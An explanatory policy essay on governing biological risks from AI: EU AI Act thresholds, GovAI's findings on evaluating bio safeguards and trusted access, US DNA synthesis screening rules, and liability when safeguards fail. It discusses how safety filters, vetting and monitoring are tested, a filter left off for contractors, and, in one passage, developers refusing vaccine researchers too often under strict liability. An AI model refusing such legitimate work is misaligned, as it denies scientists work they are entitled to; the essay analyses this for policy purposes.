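Many biological models probably also fall outside the Act's rules for general-purpose AI. Tech Policy Press' *Biological AI Is Slipping Through Europe's AI Law* attributes this to the European Commission's guidelines, under which a model normally counts as general-purpose only if it used more than 10²³ computing operations in training and can generate language, images from text or video from text.

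Evo 2 shows the effect of the second condition. A common estimate of the computation used to train a model is 6 × *N* × *D*, where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the amount of training data. Evo 2 has 40 billion parameters and was trained on 9 trillion DNA letters, so it needed about 2 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly 20 times the threshold. But it generates DNA, so it would not normally count. This is odd because the Act lists work with biological sequences among the criteria for deciding whether a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm across the EU.

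The law is much stricter with the leading chatbots. The Act presumes that a general-purpose AI (GPAI) model poses a systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. Its developer must then test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The voluntary *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) describes how to meet these duties. The risks that signatories must assess include chemical and biological weapons. Companies that don't sign must still obey the Act, but can show compliance in another way.

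GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* (October 2026) finds that the rules leave companies a lot of discretion. One company may measure how much its model helps novices while another compares its own with experts, so the EU's AI Office cannot easily tell which model is riskier. The office also has little information about what companies do when they discover a new danger.

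Evaluations are particularly weak on trusted access, because they have concentrated on the version of a model that the public uses. Suppose tests show that a company's filters stop 99% of dangerous requests. That figure doesn't apply to vetted scientists who use the model with some of those filters removed. For them, safety depends on how well they are vetted, how secure their accounts are and how well their use is monitored afterwards, each of which needs its own tests. An evaluator could, for instance, submit false applications and count how many the company approves.

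GovAI recommends that companies evaluate trusted access separately, report how well their safeguards work, and decide in advance how they will respond to each level of capability. It also recommends a standard format for reporting uplift. These reports could give regulators the miss rates that companies rarely publish, even if the details stayed confidential. Some of the recommendations would require new guidance from the AI Office or a revised code.

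The AI Office is also acquiring its own tests. In February 2026, SecureBio (2026) announced that it would develop biological evaluations for the office as part of a group of organisations. GovAI belongs to the same group, so it has expertise on the problem but also an interest in how much testing the EU requires.

### The law on DNA screening

The United States has had a rule on DNA screening since 2024. According to *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a page from ASPR, the federal preparedness agency, scientists with federal life-science funding had to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that followed the framework. The May 2025 executive order called for a replacement within 90 days, but the replacement arrived 15 months late, on November 5, 2026.

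The new policy relies less on suppliers' own assurances. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will test and verify screening systems, and the government will publish a list of approved suppliers, according to the CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. Suppliers must screen orders of 50 or more nucleotides (DNA letters), verify their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. New benchtop synthesis machines will have to block any job that a verified screening system has not authorised. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

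The penalties fall on recipients of funding, who can lose it immediately and remain ineligible for up to five years. One researcher's violation can count against a whole institution. Universities therefore have a strong reason to block purchases from unapproved suppliers instead of trusting each laboratory to check the list.

The largest gap is that U.S. DNA screening policy covers only federal grantees, a limit raised in NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* Private companies and individuals can still buy from suppliers that do not screen, and suppliers with only private customers have little reason to pay for screening. Two bills in Congress would extend screening to the rest of the market. California is considering its own law, but The Scientist's *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* warns that a patchwork of state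 rules would be hard to administer and easy to avoid.

Experts quoted in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王方, 2026) welcome the policy but see other limits. Drew Endy of Stanford calls the move to verification real progress, but doubts that NIST will get enough money to do so much so quickly. Kevin Esvelt of MIT worries that short sequences are exempt and that biosafety officers will have far more work. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins notes that the rules for benchtop machines do not cover those already in laboratories. She also wants more spending on vaccines and hospitals, which would help in a pandemic whatever its cause.

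The EU does not yet have an equivalent. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed mandatory screening as part of a Biotech Act, which the European Parliament and member states must still approve. American rules may affect European suppliers sooner. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that conditions on sales to the US could spread screening to other countries without a treaty. A German company selling to American universities, for example, would have to meet the US standard.

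### Who answers when a safeguard fails?

Suppose a student asks an AI agent to plan an experiment. A guard approves the plan, a robot mixes two incompatible chemicals, and the explosion injures a technician. The guard's developer may have ignored reports of similar mistakes, the university may have delayed installing an update for six months, and the student may have dismissed a warning. All three could have contributed, and the dispute is about who should bear most of the responsibility.

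The Commission's guidelines hold researchers responsible, at least for the work they publish. This suits a scientific paper, because the authors chose the question and can check the references. It suits an automated laboratory such as AutoDNA less well, because the customer may not be able to recognise a dangerous plan.

The US screening policy places much more of the burden on institutions, which control purchases, training and equipment and can stop a project when a student cannot. But a university that could lose five years of funding may hide a mistake. GovAI's registry of near misses would work better if honest reports did not lead to severe penalties unless someone had acted recklessly.

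Developers are responsible for failures that nobody else can see. Scientists could not have known that Anthropic's biology filters were off for its contractors for eleven months. American courts sometimes judge negligence by asking whether

*B* < *P* × *L*,

where *B* is the cost of a precaution, *P* is the probability of harm without it and *L* is the size of the loss. Suppose regular tests of a filter cost $50,000 a year and remove a one-in-a-million yearly chance of a disaster that costs $1 trillion. The expected loss is $1 million, so a company that skipped the tests would have been careless. In practice, *P* is usually a guess, which leaves a lot for lawyers to argue about.

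A revised EU directive makes it easier to hold software companies liable for injuries. It treats software, including AI, as a product, so a person hurt by a defect does not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. The directive applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. It excludes free, open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, which would include many university models. The injured person must still show that the defect caused the harm, which is difficult if someone else deliberately misused the model.

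Strict liability could make developers too cautious. A company that pays for every harmful answer but loses little by refusing a vaccine researcher will refuse too often. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues therefore recommend combining mandatory safety requirements with liability "safe harbors", legal protection for companies that take steps such as independent audits and thorough red-teaming. Companies might take only the listed steps and stop looking for new problems, so someone would have to keep the list up to date.

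Feldman, Feldman and Anton (2026) believe that filters cannot reliably recognise dangerous biology. In *Know Your Scientist*, they propose shifting attention from what a biological model produces to who is using it, with three tiers of checks modelled on banks' anti-money-laundering rules. A bank has to verify its customers but is not automatically to blame for every crime they commit. An AI company would likewise have a good defence if it had checked a scientist properly and the scientist had lied, but not if it had ignored an obviously false identity.

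Responsibility for a failure should probably fall on whoever had control over what went wrong. The user should answer for lying about a project, the institution for leaving a former employee's account open, and the developer for a filter that was not running. If several parties contributed, a court can divide the damages, but it needs a record of what the user asked, which version of the filter approved it and who saw the warnings. If a laboratory has chosen zero data retention and kept no logs of its own, an injured technician may never be able to prove who was at fault.
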